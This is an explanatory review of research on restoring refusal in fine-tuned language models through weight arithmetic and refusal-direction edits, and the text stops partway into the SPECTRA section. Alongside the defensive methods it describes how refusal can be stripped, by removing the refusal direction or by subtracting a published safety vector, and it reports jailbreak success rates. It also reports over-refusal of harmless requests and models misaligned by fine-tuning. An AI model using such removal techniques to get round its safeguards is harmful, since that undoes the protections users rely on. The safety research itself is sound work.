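# Transferring refusal and harmlessness between language models without data

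## What is being transferred, and what "without data" means

Developers align chat models by training them to decline harmful requests and otherwise be useful. Later changes often undo part of this training. A derived model, made by adapting an aligned model to a new task, compressing it, or training another model on its answers, may help with requests that the original declined. Transferring refusal means copying the behaviour from an aligned model (the source model) into one that has lost it or never had it (the target model). Researchers have looked for ways to do this without collecting a new set of safety examples.

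Suppose a company building an assistant for clinics downloads an open chat model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on medical questions and answers. The fine-tuned model is better at medicine but also more likely to give dangerous advice. The original developer never released the examples it used to train the model to refuse, and the company has none of its own. The company does have both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

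Medical training can weaken a model's refusal, but it does not always do so, and whether a model appears more or less safe after training can depend on the test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, gave unsafe content in reply to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical model built on Llama-3.1-8B, did so for 61.2%, while another medical version of the same model did so for only 4.8%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with UltraMedical safer than its starting model and three other medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) less safe. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026)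 note that the usual repair is more training on preferred and rejected answers, which are often unavailable for a specialised domain.

### Refusal and harmlessness

Refusal is declining a harmful request. Harmlessness is the broader disposition not to give harmful output, whether or not the model refuses, and a model can have either one without the other.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how refusal can fall short. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical information. It declined the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise. Their alternative is to reward each answer with the product of its safety and helpfulness scores, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer then gets no reward, and a model can do well without refusing by offering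 harmless general guidance that stays within the rules.

Conversely, a model can still refuse harmful requests but behave harmfully elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models showed a range of harmful behaviour unrelated to coding, including claiming that humans should be enslaved. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model in this state can still refuse direct harmful requests. Copying refusals into it would therefore not address its other harmful behaviour.

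### Three places to copy from

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers that those weights produce for one particular input. Each token starts as a vector *x*, and every layer adds to it twice:

*h* = *x* + Attention(*x*), then *x*′ = *h* + MLP(*h*)

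Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

Refusal and harmlessness can be copied through a model's weights, activations or output probabilities. Subtracting an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned counterpart gives a safety vector, which can be added to another model of the same shape. Comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a refusal direction, and the target model's activations can be pushed along it. Distillation trains the target to match the aligned model's output probabilities, and it works between models of different shapes.

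In distillation, a student model trains to reproduce a teacher model's output. The student can imitate the teacher's text or match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. Matching the distribution usually means minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), where *p* is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In off-policy distillation the student trains on text it did not write, whereas in on-policy distillation it writes the text and the teacher scores it. The choice of text matters for refusal because the teacher can't demonstrate refusing harmful requests if the text contains none.

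LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition, so that the new matrix is *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA matters for transfer because it keeps the whole effect of the fine-tuning in a small, separate set of weights, which researchers can inspect, rescale or alter after training.

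### Benign fine-tuning weakens refusal

The early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers with nothing harmful in it. The rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

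Newer models behave the same way. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. How much refusal weakened depended largely on the style of the data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened it in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA) mostly left it intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics set raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points.

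The MedQA result conflicts with one in *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 62% to 67% of harmful test prompts after LoRA tuning on MedQA. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after tuning on the same dataset. Those runs used only 1,600 examples each, and the two teams used different test prompts and judges. Neither paper establishes which difference matters. Longer training does not always make a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tracks four models through five passes over each of several datasets. Harmful output generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell, and the two largest models finished about where they had begun.

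To see what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell harmful from harmless requests in each aligned model. They then applied the frozen probe to the derived models at two token positions. At the last token of the request, the probe kept 97% to 113% of its original separation between the two kinds of request, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, it kept a median of 38% in models whose refusal had weakened and 87% in models whose refusal had held.

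This affects how hard the transfer should be. If the target still represents a request as harmful but no longer turns that into a refusal, a method has to restore only that step and need not teach the target what harm is. It is then more plausible that a small edit could work with little or no data. The evidence is correlational, though, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. On requests from sources the probe had not been fitted on, it kept a median of 84% at the request in the weakened models, so the information was not fully intact there.

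### Four grades of "without data"

Strictly, a data-free method uses no collected examples. Papers use the phrase more loosely, so it helps to grade methods by what they still need:

1. Weights only. Nobody runs the models on any text to build the repair.
2. Inputs that the models generate themselves.
3. Unrelated benign prompts, collected from outside but with no connection to safety.
4. A small set of harmful prompts, with no example answers.

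SafeLoRA meets grade 1. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, the method takes the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, and projects a LoRA update onto that difference wherever the update departs too far from it. The unaligned weights can come from a base model, the version from before alignment, which many developers publish. If there is no published base model, someone has to make an unaligned copy, and the obvious way is to train on harmful examples, which requires some data. Asif and Amiri used ten synthetic examples, after which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to between 69% and 75% of test prompts.

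"Training-free" is a different claim, because it rules out gradient-based training but doesn't specify what data the method uses. SPECTRA (Chhabra et al.) is training-free and needs no safety data from the medical or legal domain. It does need harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction, held-out prompts to choose among the candidates, and another harmful set to find the part of each weight matrix to edit, so it belongs in grade 4.

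| Family of methods | What it still needs | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or projecting onto a weight difference (SafeLoRA) | An unaligned counterpart; harmful examples if somebody has to make one | 1, if a base model exists |
| Writing a refusal direction into the weights (SPECTRA) | Harmful and harmless prompts | 4 |
| Carrying a direction between unlike models | As a rule, inputs that both models read, plus harmful prompts to find the direction | 4 |
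| Distillation on text that the models write | A teacher to run; sometimes seed prompts | 2, or 4 if the seeds are harmful |
| Distillation on unrelated text | Neutral prompts and the teacher's replies | 3 |

The transfer in the last row can work, although it seems as though it should not. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a student trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher became misaligned itself, an effect known as subliminal learning.

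The grades describe how a method builds its repair, not how its settings are chosen. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and rank of their edit separately for each model. Checking whether refusal has come back also requires giving the repaired model harmful requests. The clinic company would therefore need some harmful prompts for testing even with a grade 1 method.

### Measuring success

The main measure is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Not all papers count successes the same way. Chhabra and colleagues sort every answer into refusal or successful attack, with no category for safe answers that aren't refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one judge to measure compliance and another to measure harmfulness in the same Alpaca-trained models. Compliance was generally higher, and in the smallest model the two measures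 often moved in opposite directions during training.

The choice of requests matters as much, because a standard test can miss a model's failures. The medical Llama-2 model that Chhabra and colleagues set out to repair had an attack success rate of 0% on 100 standard harmful prompts, but 28.8% on medical safety prompts and 31% under an automated attack that searches for text to break the refusal.

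Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and some methods come close to this. Chhabra and colleagues compared ways of strengthening refusal in five fine-tuned models. Activation addition, which adds the refusal direction while the model runs, raised refusals of harmless instructions by 94 percentage points on average, while SPECTRA raised them by 0.2. However, the harmless instructions came from Alpaca, and few of those resemble anything dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench are harder tests because they include harmless prompts that look harmful. In aligned models, the probe that Cao and colleagues read just before the answer already flagged 47% to 83% of OR-Bench's hard set, so a method that amplifies this signal could pass on Alpaca and still block legitimate questions about topics such as drug overdoses.

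A repair should also preserve what the model gained from fine-tuning. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.9% of GSM8K problems correctly before fine-tuning and 68.5% after ordinary LoRA. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, losing most of the gain. Another SafeLoRA version kept 67.8% accuracy with 3.2% harmful answers, so the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the settings.

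Loss of skill can also distort the safety score. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models in the same study replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the automated judge, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of coherence with the safety score.

Distillation studies can also use the transfer ratio, which is the student's change in a behaviour divided by the teacher's. If a teacher's rate of harmful answers went up by 40 points and its student's by 10, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio becomes unstable when the teacher has barely changed.

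All these numbers are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly minor changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If two methods are each run once, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one is better.

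## Adding back a weight difference

The clinic company in the earlier example holds the weights of the original chat model and of its own fine-tuned version. With a third set, from an unaligned version of the chat model, it could compute the safety vector *v* and add some multiple of it to the fine-tuned model:

*v* = aligned weights − unaligned weights

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + *λv*

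The number *λ* (lambda) sets the strength of the repair. Each entry of *v* is added to the weight in the same position, so all the models must have the same shape. They must also share a common ancestor, a model that each of them was further trained from. Otherwise, weights in the same position can have different functions in different models. A later section covers methods for models without a common ancestor.

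Suppose a model had only two weights, one for medical skill and one for refusal. The aligned chat model is (1, 2) and its unaligned copy is (1, 0), so subtracting the copy from the chat model gives a safety vector of (0, 2). Medical fine-tuning changes the chat model to (3, 0.5), increasing its skill but removing most of its refusal. Adding 0.75 times the safety vector gives (3, 0.5) + (0, 1.5) = (3, 2), which restores refusal to its original value and leaves medical skill unchanged.

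Now suppose the unaligned copy also differs from the chat model in skill and is at (2, 0). The vector becomes (−1, 2), and the same repair gives (2.25, 2). Refusal returns as before, but the model's medical skill falls by 0.75.

The choice of *λ* also matters. With *λ* = 1, the first vector gives (3, 2.5), which is more refusal than the original model had and might show up as over-refusal. A real model has billions of unlabelled weights, and one weight can serve several purposes. In practice, one has to find a vector that changes little besides refusal and choose how much of it to add.

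### Plain addition

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced an early version of this repair, called RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic). RESTA builds on the finding that adding the weight change from training on a task makes a model better at that task, while subtracting it makes the model worse.

Bhardwaj and colleagues made the unaligned counterpart by fine-tuning the aligned model on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers. This removes refusal and leaves most other abilities alone, so the weight difference between the two models should consist mainly of safety. They decided against using the base model, the obvious choice, because alignment training usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between a base model and a chat model contains both.

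That choice means RESTA isn't data-free, because it needs harmful questions and answers to them. This is more than even grade 4 in the earlier list allows, and the two later methods in this section need the same data. However, this work only has to be done once for each starting model. The team made one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and used each on five fine-tuned models. A developer could in principle publish such a vector, and users would then need only weights. But anyone could also subtract it from the aligned model to get the unaligned copy.

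RESTA is based on the idea that fine-tuning moves the model to where it should be for the task, but also moves it some distance *c* backwards along the safety vector *v*. Adding *λv* leaves an error of (*c* − *λ*)*v*, which vanishes when *λ* equals *c*. Nobody knows *c* in advance, and the damage need not lie exactly along *v*. RESTA sets *λ* to 0.5 for every model.

Before the addition, an optional step called DARE (Drop and REscale) resets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and divides the rest by 0.7, which keeps their expected total the same. This is meant to leave fewer changes that interfere with the safety vector.

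The team tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on everyday instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on school mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to harmful questions. Averaged over three existing benchmarks, RESTA lowered the attack success rate from 18.6% to 5.1% (with DARE) for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The full fine-tuning figures look slightly low, because the paper's per-dataset results average about 10.9% and 2.0%. The original chat model's rate was about 1.5% on each benchmark.

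The repair was less complete on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions the team wrote. After LoRA fine-tuning, adding the vector lowered the rate from 33.6% to 12.2%. That was still more than five times the original model's 2.2%, even though some CatQA questions had been used to make the unaligned copy. The vector was made with English questions and worked only partly in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, it lowered the rate for fully fine-tuned models from 45.5% to 24.1%, compared with 10.2% for the original.

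Adding the difference back lowered task scores only slightly. Without DARE, the average relative loss was 2.4% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and 0.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The largest loss was on a coding test, where accuracy fell from 15.9% to 14.6%. The team also tried a range of strengths on one model. Its task score stayed steady until *λ* reached about 1, by which point safety had returned to the original level, so 0.5 was probably lower than necessary for that model. The tests did not measure over-refusal, which would be expected to rise first if *λ* were too high.

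### Training a cleaner vector

A fixed strength did not work well on other models. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied RESTA to three public models built on Llama 3 8B. On BioMedical-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, RESTA raised the attack success rate from 8.3% to 23.3% and lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 73.7% to 61.7%. It had almost no effect on a coding model from the Mistral family (64.8% before and 64.5% after).

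Their own method, EnchTable, starts from the same kind of unaligned copy but trains it differently. In ordinary fine-tuning, every step changes how the network will respond to the next one, and the final weight difference picks up side effects along the way. EnchTable trains a linear approximation of the network instead:

output(*θ*) ≈ output(*θ*₀) + (*θ* − *θ*₀) · ∇output(*θ*₀)

Here *θ*₀ stands for the aligned weights, *θ* for the weights under training, and ∇ for the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The gradient is fixed at its value for the aligned model, so the output is linear in the weight change. Earlier research on task arithmetic found that vectors trained this way interfere less with each other when added to the same model.

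The method then sets the strength separately for each target. It measures the size of a weight change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and chooses

*λ* = 0.1 × (size of the fine-tuning change) / (size of *v*)

The addition is therefore at most a tenth as large as the change fine-tuning made to the weights. Calculating this requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which the clinic company has.

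EnchTable also scales the safety vector separately in each layer. It uses singular value decomposition to break both the layer's part of the safety vector and its fine-tuning change into directions ranked by importance, then computes a score *s* for how much their leading directions overlap. It multiplies the layer's part of the safety vector by *e*^(−*s*), so a layer with no overlap keeps all of its part, and a layer with a score of 1 keeps 37%.

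The table gives results for the three Llama 3 models, with EnchTable editing only MLP weights. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then task accuracy.

| Repair | Coding model | Mathematics model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% / 67.4% | 47.1% / 59.7% | 8.3% / 73.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 4.8% / 53.7% | 57.6% / 3.0% | 4.8% / 56.9% |
| RESTA | 2.0% / 61.6% | 4.2% / 44.3% | 23.3% / 61.7% |
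| EnchTable | 1.9% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 59.6% | 0.2% / 73.8% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own aligned version, had an attack success rate of 3.0% on the same questions. EnchTable achieved a lower rate in all three cases and lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. Wu and colleagues intend the method to work even on models that developers fine-tuned straight from a base model, so the vector can in principle add refusal to a model that never had it.

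Results on other families were more mixed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the attack success rate fell from 32.4% to 5.4%, about the same as with RESTA, and coding accuracy rose by 4 points. In the Mistral model the rate fell only to 15.0%. On a Llama 3 model fine-tuned with LoRA, SafeLoRA was safer (2.7% against 5.1%) and lost only about one more point of accuracy. But SafeLoRA failed on the Qwen and Mistral models, as it had on the mathematics model. It reduced the Qwen model's coding accuracy from 68.3% to zero and raised its attack success rate to 57.5%, and it made the Mistral model less safe and less accurate.

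The team also tested the method's two components separately on the coding model, this time editing attention weights. With linearised training but no rescaling, the attack success rate stayed at 80.6%, presumably because the raw vector was too small to have much effect. With rescaling but ordinary training, the rate fell only to 63.7%, and accuracy dropped by almost 10 points. Using both reduced the attack success rate to 2.9% and accuracy by about 4 points.

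As the team raised the vector's scaling factor from 0.1, harmful answers became rarer up to about 0.12 and then more common again. The model was safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 0.10 and 0.14, a narrow range that the team needed harmful test prompts to find. Training the unaligned copy too little produced a vector that hurt task performance without improving safety, and too much training seemed to make the vector specific to the harmful examples used.

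Finally, the team tried ten jailbreaks, ways of rewording or disguising a request to get past refusal. Against rewordings such as slang and role play, the repaired models usually gave harmful answers less than 10% of the time. Persuasion that misrepresented the purpose of the request worked more often. The repaired coding and mathematics models still complied in 25% to 45% of these cases, compared with over 80% before the repair and around 60% for Meta's aligned version.

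### Keeping only part of the vector

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also modifies the vector after training. It makes an unaligned copy and subtracts it in the usual way, then removes the parts of the difference that seem unrelated to safety. In the two-number example, it would start with (−1, 2), keep only the part along the refusal axis, and add (0, 2).

To find the equivalent of that axis in a real model, LSSF (Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion) runs the aligned model on 128 harmful prompts paired with the model's own refusals. It records what each weight matrix outputs and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these outputs vary most. If the columns of a matrix *U* are the leading directions, the cleaned vector for that weight matrix is

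*v*′ = *UU*ᵀ*v*

This keeps only the part of *v* that writes into the leading directions, a restricted set called a low-rank subspace.

LSSF keeps a different number of directions for each matrix. Each direction accounts for a share *pᵢ* of the total squared variation, and LSSF adds directions until they cover a set fraction, such as 90%, of the entropy −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. It therefore keeps few directions for a matrix whose safety-related output is concentrated in a few. LSSF can also give the leading direction extra weight, such as 1.5, tapering to 1 for the last direction kept. The entropy fraction and the leading weight replace a single *λ*.

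Zhou and colleagues mixed harmful examples into their fine-tuning data, so their target models had lost more refusal than benign fine-tuning usually removes. One target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with LoRA to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. It answered safely on only 4% of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and sorted 63% of questions correctly. LSSF raised the share of safe answers to 100% and sorting accuracy to 64%. RESTA raised the share of safe answers to 33% but lowered accuracy to 25%.

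Another version of the same model was fully fine-tuned on Chinese medical conversations. LSSF raised the model's share of safe answers on CatQA from 12% to 99% and lowered BLEU, a measure of how closely its medical answers matched the reference answers, from 0.44 to 0.42. RESTA raised the share of safe answers to 97% but lowered BLEU to 0.18.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESTA, because the team ran it with *λ* = 1, twice the strength its developers used. The gap was also smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where BLEU after the same medical fine-tuning was 0.34 with RESTA and 0.42 with LSSF. The team calls its safety scores refusal rates, but they come from Llama Guard, which only labels an answer safe or unsafe, so a harmless non-answer counts as a refusal. As with RESTA, the tests did not cover over-refusal.

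A separate experiment gives better evidence that the projection removes something unwanted. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already fairly safe, to resist jailbreaks. Its safety score on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When the team added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model, AdvBench again reached 98%, and both general scores stayed at their original levels. At least for this model and dataset, most of the damage came from the part of the change that the projection discards.

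### Where transferable refusal sits in the network

To save memory, Wu and colleagues edited only the MLP weights in the middle 8 of 32 layers to get the EnchTable results in the table. This was their safest variant on all three models. Much of the vector may therefore be unnecessary.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) looked for the necessary part directly, by copying selected weights from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart and counting how many refusals transferred. Copying these weights is the same as adding only the matching entries of the safety vector, with *λ* = 1.

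The experiments used two pairs of models. In the first, RealSafe-R1-7B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with added safety training, so the difference between them comes mostly from that training. The second pairs a safety-tuned Llama model with the base model Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference also includes ordinary instruction tuning. The test set contained only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered.

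Copying MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying attention weights. On 100 such prompts, copying all of RealSafe's MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all its attention weights produced 8. MLP weights also led by a factor of at least 2.7 on each of three smaller test sets, for both pairs. Part of this gap may exist because MLP layers have more parameters. According to Wu and colleagues, they hold nearly four times as many as attention layers in Llama 3 8B, and Zong and colleagues did not correct for the difference.

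The model with transplanted MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the model with transplanted attention weights. The team chose harmless prompts that were likely to be wrongly refused, so 33% is not an estimate of the over-refusal rate in everyday use. Still, the result suggests that copying the MLP weights wholesale also copies the source model's mistakes.

To narrow the location further, the researchers divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and at each step added the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11, counting from zero, came first in all six searches (two model pairs on three test sets), but this agreement rests on small numbers. In the Llama pair, that block alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30 on the three sets. For RealSafe, on the larger set of 100 prompts, it produced 13, while the next best block produced 11.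 Refusal is therefore more concentrated in the middle of the network than elsewhere, but no single block accounts for most of it.

Adding more blocks also did not always help. On the 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 as the team added more, then fell to 61 with all seven. The team sampled answers with some randomness, so a drop of three could be chance. The drop was larger on one of the smaller sets. With six blocks, the model refused 24 of 30 harmful prompts and 9 of 30 harmless ones. With all seven, it refused 19 and 11, which is worse on both. Adding the whole safety vector is thus not necessarily the best way to use it, even when the target is the model that the vector came from.

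### Whether safety has directions of its own

LSSF and SafeLoRA both assume that safety occupies directions in weight space that a method can separate from everything else the model has learned. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no support for it.

They took the leading directions of the weight difference between each aligned model and its base model as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace, and used random directions as a control. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have captured more of the change from training on harmful answers than of the change from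 training on mathematics.

The candidate subspace captured about the same share of the weight changes from mathematics training and from harmful training. For both, the part it captured had a larger effect on behaviour than the part captured by random directions. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, with a quarter of the directions, mathematics accuracy reached 53% in the candidate subspace and 50% in random directions. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, reached 1.80 in the candidate subspace and 1.65 in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changing the weights in the candidate subspace has a large effect on behaviour of any kind.

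The reverse operation failed too. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematics accuracy, and did so faster than removing random directions. The researchers repeated the tests on ten individual layers of one model and found no layer where harmfulness changed independently of mathematics accuracy.

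They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap, on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (identical directions). In every model and every layer, harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment. This is unexpected, because harmful fine-tuning undoes what alignment did.

This matters for all three repair methods, because their safety vector is the weight change from harmful fine-tuning with its sign reversed. If that change shares its main directions with the change from learning mathematics, adding the raw vector is likely to disturb mathematical skill, and RESTA did lower the mathematics model's score by 15 points. But two changes can share the same directions and still have different effects, because they can combine those directions differently. In the runs by Cao and colleagues described earlier, training on school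 mathematics mostly left refusal intact.

The finding conflicts less with the localization study than the two titles suggest. Zong and colleagues asked which weights are enough to transfer refusal, and did not check whether those weights also serve other functions. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any linear set of directions affects only safety. Refusal could well depend heavily on the middle MLP layers even if general abilities use them too, and the 33 over-refusals are consistent with that. Ponkshe and colleagues dispute that the directions controlling refusal affect only safety and stay the same when the model changes. They do not deny that a single direction in a model's activations can switch refusal on or off, which the next section covers.

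Ponkshe and colleagues disagree more directly with LSSF, which says that the safety subspace is separate from general capabilities and stays stable during fine-tuning. However, they derived their subspaces from weight differences and used them to filter new training, whereas LSSF derives its subspace from the model's outputs when it refuses and uses it to filter the safety vector. LSSF can also be useful without complete separation, as long as moving along the chosen directions restores a lot of refusal and reduces skill only a little.

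LSSF's good repair scores are therefore compatible with the negative result, and they don't prove that safety has its own subspace. An experiment could help settle whether it does by taking the useful weight change from mathematics training, removing the part inside LSSF's subspace, and measuring how much skill is left. If the subspace is separate, accuracy should barely change. Neither team reports trying this.

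## Writing a refusal direction into the weights

A safety vector has billions of entries, and many of them may have nothing to do with refusal. The methods in this section instead start from a single direction in activation space, which has only 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B and largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They then edit the weights to add more of that direction to the model's activations.

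### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the end of the request and the start of the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

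*r* = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

This gives one candidate direction for every layer and token position. The team used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose one that strongly affected refusal and changed little else. Adding the chosen *r* to the activations in its layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous. Anyone with access to the weights can also remove the direction, and the model then largely stops refusing.

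One direction may not cover every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of several sets of prompts that a model should decline, then compares these directions. The weight edits below all use a single direction.

Benign fine-tuning weakens the signal along the refusal direction by about as much as it weakened the probe signal described earlier. In the models that Cao and colleagues tested, harmful and harmless requests kept a median of 43% of their original separation along this direction where refusal had weakened, and 88% where it had held. When their probe was read at the same token, the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had not moved. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and the aligned model's harmful requests average 1, the median position was 0.39 for harmful requests that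 weakened models answered and 0.62 for those they still refused.

If the signal has become too weak, strengthening it might restore refusal. Cao and colleagues did not test this or claim that the weaker signal causes the lost refusals. Fine-tuning can also change the refusal direction itself. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the direction during the instruction tuning of three models and found that it drifted steadily, and fastest in the early stages. Anyone repairing a fine-tuned model therefore has to choose between the original model's direction and the fine-tuned model's own.

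### Strengthening what is already there

Let *W* be a matrix that writes into the token vector, such as the output matrix of an attention or MLP block, and let *h* = *Wx* be its output for some input *x*. With *r* scaled to length 1, the simplest strengthening edit is

*W*′ = *W* + *α r r*ᵀ*W*

The new output is *h* + *α*(*r*ᵀ*h*)*r*. Since *r*ᵀ*h* measures how much of the refusal direction the output already contains, the edit multiplies that amount by 1 + *α* and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit needs no extra computation when the model runs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that it can't create a behaviour whose direction is absent from the activations, because it only scales what is there.

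Glass and colleagues credit this edit to ROSI (Rank-One Safety Injection), the method that Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Turning the Spell Around*. The formula in the ROSI paper is slightly different:

*W*′ = *W* + *α r w̄*ᵀ

Here *w̄* is the average of the rows of *W*. The push along *r* is proportional to *w̄*ᵀ*x*, the average of the entries of *h*. Nothing in the formula makes this average larger for harmful requests, so ROSI is closer to a general push towards refusal than to an amplifier of the existing signal.

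Writing a refusal direction into the weights worked well on models that were already aligned. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed a direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and used it to edit every matrix that writes into the token vector. On CatQA, the share of safe answers rose in all nine models, including from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat and from 98.2% to 99.1% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Compliance with harmless Alpaca instructions fell by 7.2 points in the smallest model, about 3 in another small one, and less than 2 in the rest.

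The team also tried Dolphin models, which their developers had tuned to drop refusal. These models refused too little for the usual comparison to find a direction. The team therefore computed *r* with a system prompt telling the model to decline harmful requests, then removed the prompt after the edit. The share of safe answers rose from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 50% to 86% in a Qwen version. Without the temporary prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe.

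The 100% result applies only to plainly worded questions. Against a set of role-play jailbreaks called DAN, the same Llama version still gave harmful answers 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

In the test closest to the clinic company's situation, LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of safe answers from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. Using SafeLoRA instead of ordinary LoRA gave 95.5%, and applying ROSI before the fine-tuning gave 98.6%. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that a rank-one edit, which adds only a single direction to each matrix's output, cannot easily recover a safety representation once fine-tuning has disrupted it. Another possible explanation, from SPECTRA, is that a damaged model's own direction is the wrong one to strengthen.

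### SPECTRA step by step

SPECTRA, a training-free repair method by Chhabra and colleagues, takes the refusal direction *r* from the original aligned model and writes it into one layer of the fine-tuned model. The method is also designed to limit the edit's effect to harmful requests.

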